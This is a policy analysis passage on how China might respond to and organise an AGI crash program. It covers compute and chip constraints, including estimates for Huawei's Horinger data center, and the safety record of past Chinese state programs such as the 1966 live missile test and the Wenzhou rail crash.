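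A scientist gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent divides the task into steps, assigns computing power, runs simulations, analyzes the data and writes a report. The agent supports nearly 100 scientific workflows in fields such as materials science and biotechnology, and its operators say work that used to take a day now takes about an hour. It runs on the National Supercomputing Network, which links more than 30 computing centers and serves more than a thousand institutions.

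Most of this was in place long before Genesis. China started the network in 2023 and officially opened its platform in Tianjin in April 2024. In August 2025, three months before Trump's order, the AI Plus plan called for using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Engineers could hardly have connected an agent to so many centers and prepared nearly 100 workflows in four weeks. The two Chinese experts quoted at the launch talked about giving scientists better tools and changing how they organize research, and neither mentioned the United States. The same article also describes Genesis as Washington's answer to AI Plus, so by its account each country was responding to the other.

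The network was almost certainly already planned. Officials may have chosen the launch date or the publicity with Genesis in mind, but that would be a much smaller reaction than starting a new program. The agent is also a tool for science, so even a deliberate response would have matched Genesis rather than started a race to AGI.

### Other ways Beijing could respond

Beijing could respond to a US crash program in several ways besides starting its own, and most of them would be cheaper.

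China could remain a fast follower. This would suit its strength in manufacturing and avoid paying for research that fails. The strategy works as long as the leading country cannot prevent others from catching up. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any American advantage short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Waiting is reasonable if Chinese leaders agree, but it is their most dangerous option if they expect AI to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes permanent.

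Stealing American work would help China follow faster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. The claim is sweeping and the document argues for tighter security, but China does have an incentive to steal. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Soviet Union obtained key information from the original Manhattan Project, and a stolen model would save China the cost of training its own. China would still need chips to run the model in large numbers. A US crash program would probably increase spying whether or not Beijing started one too, because there would be more worth stealing.

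Katzke and Futerman argue that if good American security keeps China from stealing the technology, and China cannot overtake the United States, it has a stronger motive to attack data centers and chip factories before the program succeeds. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because they find it hard to imagine either nuclear-armed country risking war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Cyberattacks are less risky, but nobody knows whether they could stop a program.

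Beijing's easiest response would be to spread the use of AI more widely, since that is already its policy. The China analyst Matt Sheehan argued on the podcast Your Undivided Attention that if a government had about five million leading chips and wanted its own Manhattan Project, it probably wouldn't tell local officials across the country to use AI in health care and manufacturing. If Beijing told them to stop, that would be a sign it had changed its mind. Until then, officials could respond to an American announcement by demanding faster adoption, and call this winning the AI competition.

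Beijing could also propose negotiations. Katzke and Futerman think the two governments could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, as companies can use the same data centers for commercial services and for training more capable models. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if wider agreements fail. Some Americans are interested in cooperation too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, recorded before the first dedicated US-China talks on AI, is largely an argument for seeking a shared peace, which its host calls a "Pax Robotica". An American crash program could make Beijing more eager to negotiate but less willing to trust Washington's promises.

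Finally, China could start a secret program without waiting for the United States, or could have done so already. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* argues against this, on the grounds that a country in an all-out race would not have turned down Nvidia's H20 chips. The refusal is fair evidence against a rushed program, though Beijing's wish for domestic suppliers could also explain it. If a secret program already exists, a US announcement might bring it more money but would not have caused it.

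Beijing's most likely first reaction to an American announcement is some mix of more spying, more spending on chips, louder support for AI Plus and a larger budget for state laboratories that already work on AGI. This would become a matching program only if Beijing made AGI a national goal and gave it priority over competing uses of money, chips and people, though some American officials would call it one anyway.

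### An example with invented probabilities

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much of the argument depends on what China would do anyway. Nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose that China has a 60 percent chance of starting a matching-scale program within a few years if the United States announces a crash program, and a 25 percent chance of starting one of the same size if it does not. The announcement then adds 35 percentage points. If China did start a program after the announcement, it would be tempting to blame the announcement entirely. But in 25 of every 60 such cases China would have gone ahead anyway, so the announcement made the difference in only 35 of 60, or about 58 percent. (This assumes that an announcement never puts China off.)

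| Chance without an announcement | Chance after one | Points added | Share of later programs that the announcement caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 55 | 92% |
| 25% | 60% | 35 | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0% |

Keeping quiet is very effective if the baseline is 5 percent, because the announcement then causes nearly all the risk. If the baseline is 50 percent, keeping quiet achieves little, and American planners would do better to prepare for a Chinese program that is probably coming anyway.

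The 60 percent figure also deserves suspicion. Chinese leaders must decide that AGI is feasible, that it is decisive and that they cannot catch up later, and then they must choose a crash program over the alternatives. For all four to have a 60 percent chance of happening, the probability of each, given the ones before it, must average about 88 percent. The evidence that leaders would consider AGI decisive does not justify that much confidence, though the evidence for the Party's ability to mobilize might.

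A low baseline may itself be a reason to lower the figure. Leaders who have shown little interest in racing to AGI might be hard to persuade, so the announcement might raise the chance of a Chinese program from 5 percent to 20. That makes a program four times as likely but adds only 15 percentage points.

Timing makes the baseline harder to estimate. The United States would be most likely to announce a crash program just after a striking advance in AI, and the same advance would alarm Beijing. Suppose the advance raised the chance of a Chinese program from 25 to 45 percent, and the announcement then raised it to 60. The announcement would have added 15 points, but a comparison of China before and after both events would attribute all 35 to it.

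Much of the disagreement over American policy is therefore about how much China is already doing to build AGI. Helberg said that China was already racing, and if he was right, an American program would provoke little new effort. Todd thought that China had not yet woken up, so he had good reason to fear that announcing an American program would wake it. China's published plans fit Todd's view better than Helberg's, though Hsu's account of national planning suggests that China is doing somewhat more than Todd's notes imply.

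## How would China organize an AGI program, and what would limit it?

If Beijing started a matching program, it would first have to decide who runs it. China has published no plan for one, but its earlier projects suggest three designs: a national laboratory that absorbs the best teams, a contest among companies for state support, or a consortium led by Huawei. All three would face the same shortage of chips. They differ in how much of China's compute would reach a single project and what would happen to the companies that built the country's best models.

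### A merged national laboratory

The most detailed picture of a merged laboratory is in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the arrival of superhuman AI that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In the mid-2026 chapter, Party hawks persuade China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies and preferred factories, that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer. He begins to nationalize AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent. At first the other companies share only ideas while they finish their own work, but by the end of the year they are sharing model weights (the trained parameters) and dividing tasks among their data centers.

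In a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project, China's best researchers eventually move to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone has a huge data center, offices and secure housing. The researchers' collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute. According to the publisher's summary, all the new chips that China makes or smuggles go to the zone, which comes to hold a tenth of the world's AI compute. In reality, mid-2026 passed without any announcement of this kind.

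A real merged laboratory would probably answer to the Central Science and Technology Commission, or to a special committee like the one that ran the bomb program. That body could order companies and state data centers to hand over chips, and ministries to hand over data. It would probably assign leading researchers by name and pay them well, as the bomb program did. Open-weight releases of the strongest models would almost certainly end.

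The argument for merging China's AI projects is that a model's quality depends on the compute available to one project, while a country's total may be split among dozens. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. If China put two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have 10 percent of the world total, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute.

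Those numbers now appear to overstate China's relative compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If the leading American company and the merged Chinese project held the shares of national compute that *Why America Wins* assumes, the company would have roughly three times the project's compute. This calculation also assumes that the United States hardly pools its own chips. An American crash program presumably would pool them, and if both governments pooled the same fraction, the American project would have about nine times the compute of the Chinese one.

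### Companies competing for state support

Beijing could instead leave the companies separate and make them compete. The commission would set a goal and a series of tests, and the companies that did best would receive chips, cheap electricity, public contracts and access to government data. Each company would choose its own methods. Researchers would remain company employees and could change jobs for more money or better hardware, as they do now. This approach would extend the existing practice of posting a technical problem and inviting proposals, so it would need the least new administration.

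Open-weight releases are valuable to China and could continue, perhaps with a delay for the most capable models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A Chinese company can therefore reach foreign customers without owning the chips its models run on, but only if the data centers with those chips can get the models.

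The weakness of this design is that it divides the available chips. If five companies share them equally, each can train with only a fifth of what a merged laboratory would have, and all five will use some of their share to discover the same things.

### A consortium led by Huawei

Huawei already coordinates much of the national effort to make chips, so Beijing could have it lead an AGI program too. Huawei would report to the commission, supply compute from its own data centers, and divide the research among AI companies, universities and state institutes, which would lend it researchers and contribute data. Huawei's part in the Wuhan project that Hannas and colleagues describe is a small precedent. Huawei would have a commercial reason to keep publishing some models, because popular models that run well on its chips help sell them, but it would probably withhold the best ones.

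This design puts in charge the company that controls the scarcest input, Huawei's AI chips. In September 2026 Huawei postponed global sales of these chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It was also offering clusters that link 15,488 chips to make up for each chip's lower performance.

But Huawei's experience making chips doesn't qualify it to direct AI research. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models. A Huawei-led program would require developers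 to use those chips. Huawei also develops its own Pangu models, so DeepSeek or Alibaba would be giving their methods to a competitor.

Beijing would most likely begin with competing companies and use Huawei as their supplier, because that is close to what it does already. It might merge the companies later if one pulled clearly ahead, or if leaders became convinced that a few months would decide the outcome.

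### Models and chips in late 2026

China's leading models include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 series. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at several months or more. Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

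The true gap may be wider, because outsiders mostly compare released models. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

Chinese developers have also kept up partly through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. A US crash program could do more damage than any crackdown if it kept its best models secret, because Chinese companies could not train on those models' answers.

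Chips are a much bigger problem for China than models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at most if every uncertainty is resolved in Huawei's favor.

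The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version with slower memory. These chips suit the first stage of answering a query, when a model reads the prompt, but would be a poor choice for training.

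Huawei makes 4 percent of Nvidia's output, yet China has roughly a seventh (Wang's figure) or a ninth (Parrack's) as much total compute as America. The main reason for the difference is that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented many American chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of the restricted Nvidia chips China now holds at $10 billion. If a Chinese program had to rely on new domestic chips, the compute gap with America would widen.

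Washington could also reduce China's shortage of AI compute by allowing chip exports. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would have given it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The sales stalled even though Washington had licensed them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that American rules required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. A Chinese government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably lift its restriction.

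### The Horinger calculation

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world by compute. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building in satellite images, then used the amount of heat the units could remove to calculate how much power the servers could use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s.

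Suppose Colossus 2 could train a certain model in 100 days. At 7 percent of the speed, Horinger would need about 1,430 days, or nearly four years. Five sites of Horinger's size would need about 286 days if they lost no time coordinating. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range running from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so Horinger alone could need from about 820 to 3,200 days.

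Nobody would start a four-year training run, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the record would be about 100 times higher by the time a run at Horinger finished.

But Horinger is one site, and a national program would use many. Cottier and Bye identify two other Chinese data centers that probably match or slightly exceed it, and they estimate that by August 2026 Horinger held only 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. The same division gives very different answers for larger pools of chips:

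| Chinese capacity used | H100 equivalents | Time for a 100-day Colossus 2 run |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | about 1,430 days |
| Five sites of that size | 405,000 | about 286 days |
| Every Ascend 910C sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 | about 170 days |
| Everything Huawei makes in 2026 | 880,000 | about 130 days |

The last two rows are upper limits, because the government would have to take chips from every company and agency using them. The rows also leave out the Nvidia chips in China. Still, a government willing to seize chips could train a model on the scale of Colossus 2 in months. Keeping up would be harder, because Colossus 2 is one of several American data centers of similar size, and Huawei's entire output for 2026 would not fill it.

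Coordinating chips across distant data centers would also slow training, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly and distance delays the exchange. China opened a 1,243-mile computing network in December 2025 that supposedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*. That figure deserves caution because it comes from a vendor's blog. Even if the network moves data efficiently, it might not keep hundreds of thousands of chips synchronized while they train one model.

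### Electricity, money and talent

China has plenty of electricity. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none.

However, Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per calculation as Colossus 2. Its computers use about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and those at Colossus 2 use about 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger thus uses 18 percent of the power for 7 percent of the compute. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts. That is roughly a tenth of one percent of the generating capacity China has added since 2020, so power would not hold the program back, even allowing for solar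 and wind farms that run only part of the time.

Chinese companies also have less to spend than American ones. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The state could make up much of this difference, but it still could not buy chips that are banned from sale to China.

China has more researchers, according to Wang, but many go to the United States for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A national program could offer those salaries. It could probably keep more people at home by restricting their travel, but that would discourage researchers abroad from returning.

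*Why America Wins* argues that talent would matter little anyway. It supposes that China might eventually have two to four times as much talent as the US, and compares this with a model in which AI systems multiply the available talent by 1,000 but progress speeds up only 25 times, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The article concludes that China's advantage "barely even registers" on this scale.

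That goes too far. If the relationship held for smaller numbers, four times the talent would make research nearly twice as fast. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. An advantage in talent that large could therefore cancel the compute gap between individual companies. It could not cancel a nine-to-one gap between national programs, which by the same reasoning would make American research about three times as fast. The talent advantage would also shrink as AI systems did more of the research, since a country with more chips can run more of them.

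### What mobilization does well and badly

Mobilization works well for tasks that a planner can specify. An AGI program would need land, power lines, cooling equipment and buildings, all of which China is excellent at supplying. Villages at Horinger have already made way for data centers. The state can also move chips from one user to another, which may be the most valuable thing it could do in the short run.

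If an AGI program took half of China's compute, as in *AI 2027*, hospitals, factories and the army would have to share the other half. Beijing would be giving up much of its policy of spreading AI through the economy. The United States would sacrifice little, since Parrack calculates that it could match such a program and still have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses.

Mobilization is much less effective at producing chips. Years of funding and priority have not solved the memory problem, and the lithography prototype is still far from commercial production. Construction also takes time. Builders at Horinger started clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building began running in June 2025. By August 2026 only one more was under construction, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028.

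Planners also have trouble telling good research from bad. Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, complains that worries about foreign chokepoints have led policymakers to put a lot of money into basic research, and that researchers then relabel applied projects as basic to get it. Many of these projects result only in papers that nobody uses. A generous national AGI program would attract the same relabeling.

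### Invention and scaling

In a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang argues more broadly that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", or creating something new, and strong at going "from 1 to 10", or improving and spreading it. He cites high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric vehicles as examples of this strength. He also draws on the philosopher of science Wu Guosheng, who holds that Chinese culture has favored useful learning over knowledge for its own sake.

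He therefore wants to use the whole-nation system (the translation calls it the "state mobilisation system") to create demand. Hospitals, schools, transport agencies and state-owned companies would buy Chinese AI, including products that are not quite ready, and the buyers' feedback would improve it. The state would leave the choice of technology to the market. This plan is close to the opposite of a crash program for AGI. His aim for China is "not losing", which he would count as a win.

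Recent Chinese research doesn't fit the first half of his argument very well. Huang himself says that DeepSeek-V2 matched and in places surpassed the best closed models, and that a new architecture made it much cheaper to run. A new architecture is an invention, even if it improves an existing product. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, the food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, Chinese engineers have solved some hard problems that their American competitors never had to face.

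Most of these advances are cheaper or more resourceful ways of doing what an American laboratory had already shown to be worthwhile, so a milder version of Huang's claim still holds. Some of the savings are also smaller than they first seemed. Early reports said DeepSeek had trained its famous model for $6 million, but *Why America Wins* cites later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The paper also attributes the company's success partly to buying many chips before the controls took effect.

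The cultural explanation is the weakest part, because Chinese researchers who move to American laboratories bring their culture with them and still do original work. Access to compute, freedom to pursue odd ideas and employers who tolerate failure are more convincing explanations. If so, the weakness is not permanent, and the design of a program could reduce or worsen it.

China's prospects also depend on what kind of work AGI still requires. If the remaining task is to scale up known methods, it suits China's engineers, but the chip shortage would limit them most. If AGI needs a new idea, China could get by with fewer chips, but its planners would have to recognize the idea before anyone had shown that it worked.

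### Whether central control would damage the laboratories

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. A ministry in 2022 would have been very unlikely to choose that fund to lead a national AI program over Baidu, Huawei or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DeepSeek could succeed under the current system because no official had to choose it, and merging the laboratories would lose this way of finding talent. Huang similarly asks Beijing to give local governments room to experiment so that more companies like DeepSeek can emerge.

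The founders also have reason to be careful. Wang writes that the heads of Chinese laboratories can't forget what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after 2020. Once a laboratory depended on one committee for chips, money and permission to hire, its head would be reluctant to report that the committee's favorite approach wasn't working. Strict security would also hinder research. *Why America Wins* predicts that many researchers would quit if their employer isolated them on a military base without phones. Researchers in China might not be free to quit, but unwilling researchers are unlikely to have their best ideas.

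However, competition uses a lot of chips, and China is short of them. American companies can train several similar models at once because they have so many chips. Five Chinese companies doing the same would waste a much larger share of a much smaller supply. A compromise would keep rival teams but give them one pool of chips, which a committee would reassign every few months according to test results. This might work well as long as the tests measured real ability, but with so much at stake, each team would have a strong incentive to train its models for the tests.

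The benefits of a merger would also come before the harms. A merged laboratory could use the pooled chips as soon as its engineers had connected them, and it would start with the people and ideas that years of competition had produced. The harm would come later, when the laboratory had backed a wrong approach and no rival was left to show that another worked better. Merging would therefore make most sense if Beijing believed that AGI was a year or two away. If AGI took a decade, competing companies would probably reach it before a merged laboratory could.

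## How has safety fared under political deadlines in Chinese state programs?

Chinese state programs have a mixed safety record. The 1960s weapons program tested its equipment carefully but exposed soldiers and civilians to undisclosed risks. The railway ministry built the world's largest high-speed network within a few years but put a dangerous signaling system into service. But China also flew four uncrewed spacecraft before it sent anyone into orbit, and in 2011 it stopped approving nuclear plants five days after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

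The useful questions about each case are who set the date, who could stop the work, what went wrong, and what investigators found and published. These cases are well known because of a disaster or a conspicuous decision, so they cannot show how often Chinese programs have accidents. The Long March 3B rocket, for example, crashed beside its launch site on its first flight in 1996, but by May 2024 it and its variants had flown 96 times with two failures and two partial failures.

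### Zhou Enlai's rule and how he enforced it

In 1964 Premier Zhou Enlai gave China's defense researchers a sixteen-character rule. *Three generations dedicated to space program* (Zhao Yimeng, 2021) translates it as "Earnest and serious, considerate and meticulous, sound and reliable, and absolutely safe". The last four characters literally mean "no failure in ten thousand".

The missile engineers already had procedures that helped enforce the rule. The first missile they designed themselves, the Dongfeng-2, failed on its maiden flight in March 1962. Jiang (2025) describes the response in *Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons*. Engineers under Qian Xuesen, the program's technical leader, blamed a weak engine structure and poor planning of the missile as a whole. Qian then insisted that they run every possible ground test. That November his academy listed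 19 ground tests and required a missile to undergo 17 of them before launch. The redesigned missile flew successfully in June 1964.

Zhou chaired the special committee that ran the weapons program, so he could demand evidence before each step and send people to check it. He also left room in the schedule. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, Zhou (1964) offered Mao a choice of testing the first bomb that autumn, waiting until spring, or postponing it for strategic reasons. The leaders chose autumn, but Zhou's letter of October 11 let the commanders at the test site pick a day between October 15 and 20 according to the weather. When the wind changed on the morning of a planned air drop the following May, the program halted the drop, as Zhou reported to Mao. The field commanders' report of May 10 describes how all the preparations were checked again. The bomber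 dropped its bomb on May 14, six days late.

Soldiers at the Lop Nur test site did not get the same care. According to Tong Zhao, nobody told the support troops about radiation risks, probably to maintain secrecy. When many of them later sought medical treatment, the authorities silenced them because the government considered public appeals a threat to stability.

The number of people killed by fallout is disputed. The Japanese professor Takada Jun estimated in 2009 that it was at least 190,000. But the physicist Hui Zhang has since found that China exploded its largest bombs about 2,000 to 3,000 meters above the ground or higher, where they would have produced far less fallout than surface explosions. Zhao therefore thinks Takada's estimate should be substantially lower, and he blames such figures on Beijing's secrecy.

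### The live missile test of 1966

Soon after China's first nuclear explosion in October 1964, the Party leadership decided to test a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, according to ThePrint. The United States had fired such a missile over the Pacific. China had no suitable stretch of ocean, so its missile would have to fly over populated parts of the country.

The original, much safer plan was to fly the missile with a warhead that had no nuclear fuel, which the engineers called a "cold" test, and to explode a live warhead underground. Zhou agreed. But in December 1965 the warhead's designers objected that an underground test could not show whether the warhead would work after the stress of a real flight. They wanted to fly a live warhead on the missile, though they worried that the missile might not be safe enough. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the weapons effort, warned against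 deciding lightly, and Zhou asked for several plans to compare.

On March 11, 1966, the special committee decided to run cold tests before considering a live one. Zhou wanted everything ready by the end of August. He told the missile ministry to do all it could to stop the missile from falling on the way, and told the nuclear ministry to guarantee that the warhead would not explode if the missile fell. Each ministry had to send a team into the other's institutes and factories, and a separate government office checked that they carried out the orders. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that Zhou admitted the worst outcome would be a crime against the Chinese people, and nobody clapped when the meeting ended.

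Secrecy had already complicated the engineering. Nuclear secrets were classified more highly than missile secrets, so the missile designers had to plan a compartment for a warhead they had never seen. After Qian appealed to his superiors, 14 missile specialists visited the nuclear base in Qinghai in the summer of 1965. They found that the warhead would fit, with 10 millimeters to spare on each side, if they moved some cables.

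The tests ran past Zhou's August date. On October 7 the engineers blew up a missile in flight to test its self-destruct system, and they flew cold tests on October 13 and 16. All three tests succeeded. Qian then told Zhou that the chance of the missile falling on the Liuyuan area was six in 100,000, and that this was safer than the Dutch airliner Zhou had taken to Africa.

The evidence could not support that much confidence. The same type of missile had failed once in eight flights the previous winter, although engineers had improved it since. If the failure rate had still been one in eight, both cold tests would have succeeded about 77 percent of the time. Qian's figure also covered only one area under the flight path, so it left out the risk of a crash elsewhere.

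On October 27, Zhou gave permission by telephone to fuel the missile, with instructions to launch it safely and on time, according to the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News. Seven men stayed in the underground control room after everyone else had left. Guiyang Daily (2026) reports that they had written farewell notes asking to be buried beside the missile if they died. The missile flew 894 kilometers, and its 12-kiloton warhead exploded over Lop Nur as planned.

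When Beijing announced the success, it did not mention the risk. Official histories later described the precautions and Zhou's worries, but the archives behind them are closed, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone gave the committee a more pessimistic estimate. Launch preparations could also be deadly. In 1965, liquid oxygen caught fire after a rehearsal at the same base. A young man named Wang Lai ran in to help and caught fire. He ran away from his colleagues and the fuel-laden vehicles to protect them, and died.

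A nuclear test went wrong in 1971, when a hydrogen bomb failed to release from test pilot Yang Guoxiang's aircraft. He told Bergin in *Recalling the H-Bomb that Almost Backfired* that he flew back and landed with the live bomb still attached. The story reached English-speaking readers almost four decades later.

### The Intelsat 708 launch

Early on February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite, took off from Xichang in southwestern China. It veered off course about two seconds later and hit the ground 1.5 kilometers away.

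No public evidence shows that a political leader chose the launch date. The pressure seems to have been mainly commercial, since Beijing wanted to break into the launch business. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Intelsat had signed up in 1992 for a rocket that had never flown, at a reported price of $56 million, about half the cost of a European launch. The Long March 3B carried a customer's satellite on its first flight, whereas the missile program had flown its missile eight times before it began the final tests with a warhead.

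Earlier launch failures had been warnings. By FlightGlobal's count, China had lost three commercial satellites in nine launches since 1990, including Intelsat 708, and a crash in January 1995 had killed six people on the ground.

The launch center had safety rules. Officials asked residents within 2,500 meters to leave and those up to 6,000 meters away to gather in open spaces, according to China in Space's *Intelsat-708*. Another rule called for destroying a rocket that stayed outside its safety limits for 30 to 60 seconds, but this rocket crashed after about 25 seconds.

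The launch company first confirmed four deaths and 52 injuries, and the official figures later rose to six and 57. Many people abroad suspected far more. According to The Space Review, an Israeli television channel broadcast smuggled video in March 1996 that showed flattened houses and apartment blocks without roofs. One estimate put the dead at 200 to 500, but the writer who published it later ruled out casualties on that scale because people had apparently left the area before the launch. The official death toll could be somewhat too low, but a toll in the hundreds is unlikely.

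China suspended its next commercial launch on a Long March 3 while engineers investigated. Lu Yuanjiu, who was 76 and responsible for the rocket's inertial guidance devices, spent months tracing the problem to a faulty electrical joint in the guidance platform, according to China Daily's *Lu Yuanjiu* (2024). Lu used to say that for space products, 99 points out of 100 was a fail.

An international review committee joined the Chinese engineers' investigation after insurers of the next satellite pressed China to accept it, according to the US House Select Committee's *Commercial Space Insurance*. The insurers could insist because China needed their business. But the American experts' advice could also help China improve its missiles, and the satellite's builder, Loral, later paid to settle US charges that it had shared controlled technical information. Foreign experts who found a dangerous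 fault in a Chinese AI system would face the same problem, because fixing the fault might also make the system more capable.

In the following years the Chinese space industry adopted a standard procedure called "return to zero". After a failure, engineers must locate the fault, explain how it happened, reproduce it, prove that the remedy works, and check other products for the same weakness. The Long March 3B and its improved version then made ten successful flights between 1997 and 2008.

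### High-speed rail and the Wenzhou collision

The railway ministry under Liu Zhijun planned new lines, ran the trains and regulated their safety. High-speed rail once had a status comparable to China's crewed space program, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011), so few people outside the top leadership could have slowed it. Plans for 2011–2015 called for 30,000 kilometers of new railway of all kinds and 2.8 trillion yuan of investment, as Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) reported.

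Some lines opened just before political anniversaries. The line through Wenzhou, on China's east coast, opened on September 28, 2009, three days before the People's Republic turned 60. The flagship line from Beijing to Shanghai opened on June 30, 2011, the day before the Party's 90th anniversary. By then Liu had lost his job in a corruption investigation, and his successor had cut the top speed of the fastest trains.

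On the evening of July 23, 2011, lightning blew a fuse in signaling equipment near Wenzhou. The equipment should have turned the signal red when it lost information, but it kept using the last data it had received, which showed an empty track, so the signal stayed green. Lightning had also disrupted the circuits that detect trains. One train had stopped on a viaduct, and another ran into it from behind.

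The official toll is 40 dead and 172 injured. Early reports differed, with Railway Gazette giving 39 dead and 192 injured and a caption published by PRI (2011) giving 43 dead. Yang and Cao (2012) put the economic losses at more than $30 million.

The ministry blamed lightning almost at once and within a day declared the line ready to reopen, according to Zhengzhou Evening News. Workers had pushed the front of one train and other wreckage into a pit. A railway employee told the same newspaper that they needed space for heavy equipment, but many people suspected the ministry of destroying evidence. Officials had already wound down the search when rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive about 21 hours after the crash. Zhengzhou Daily (2011) reported that workers dug up the buried wreckage on July 26 and took it to a depot.

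Under China's rail accident regulation, the railway authority normally organizes investigations of its own accidents. This time the State Council set up the investigation, and prosecutors joined it. The final report came out on December 28, more than a month after the legal deadline, and held 54 officials responsible. Investigators found serious design flaws, errors in buying the equipment, relaxed safety controls and a poor emergency response. They also criticized the ministry for releasing information late, according to Shanghai Daily's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*.

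The 50-page report was frank by Chinese standards, with diagrams, names and penalties. But the three people it held mainly responsible were easy to blame. Liu and his deputy chief engineer, Zhang Shuguang, had lost their posts before the crash, and Ma Cheng, who ran the signaling company, had died of a heart attack that August (Xin 2011, *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*). Chinese internet users complained that the government was still avoiding responsibility, according to Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report*.

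It is uncertain how much the deadline contributed to the Wenzhou crash. Haste would explain the relaxed controls and immature equipment, but corruption and the ministry's power to regulate itself could also have caused them. Slower trains were not necessarily safer, since a crash on an older line had killed 72 people in 2008. The leadership responded to Wenzhou by suspending approvals for new railways in August 2011, and it abolished the ministry in 2013. China's high-speed network has since grown to about 50,000 kilometers without another collision on that scale.

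### Human spaceflight and nuclear power

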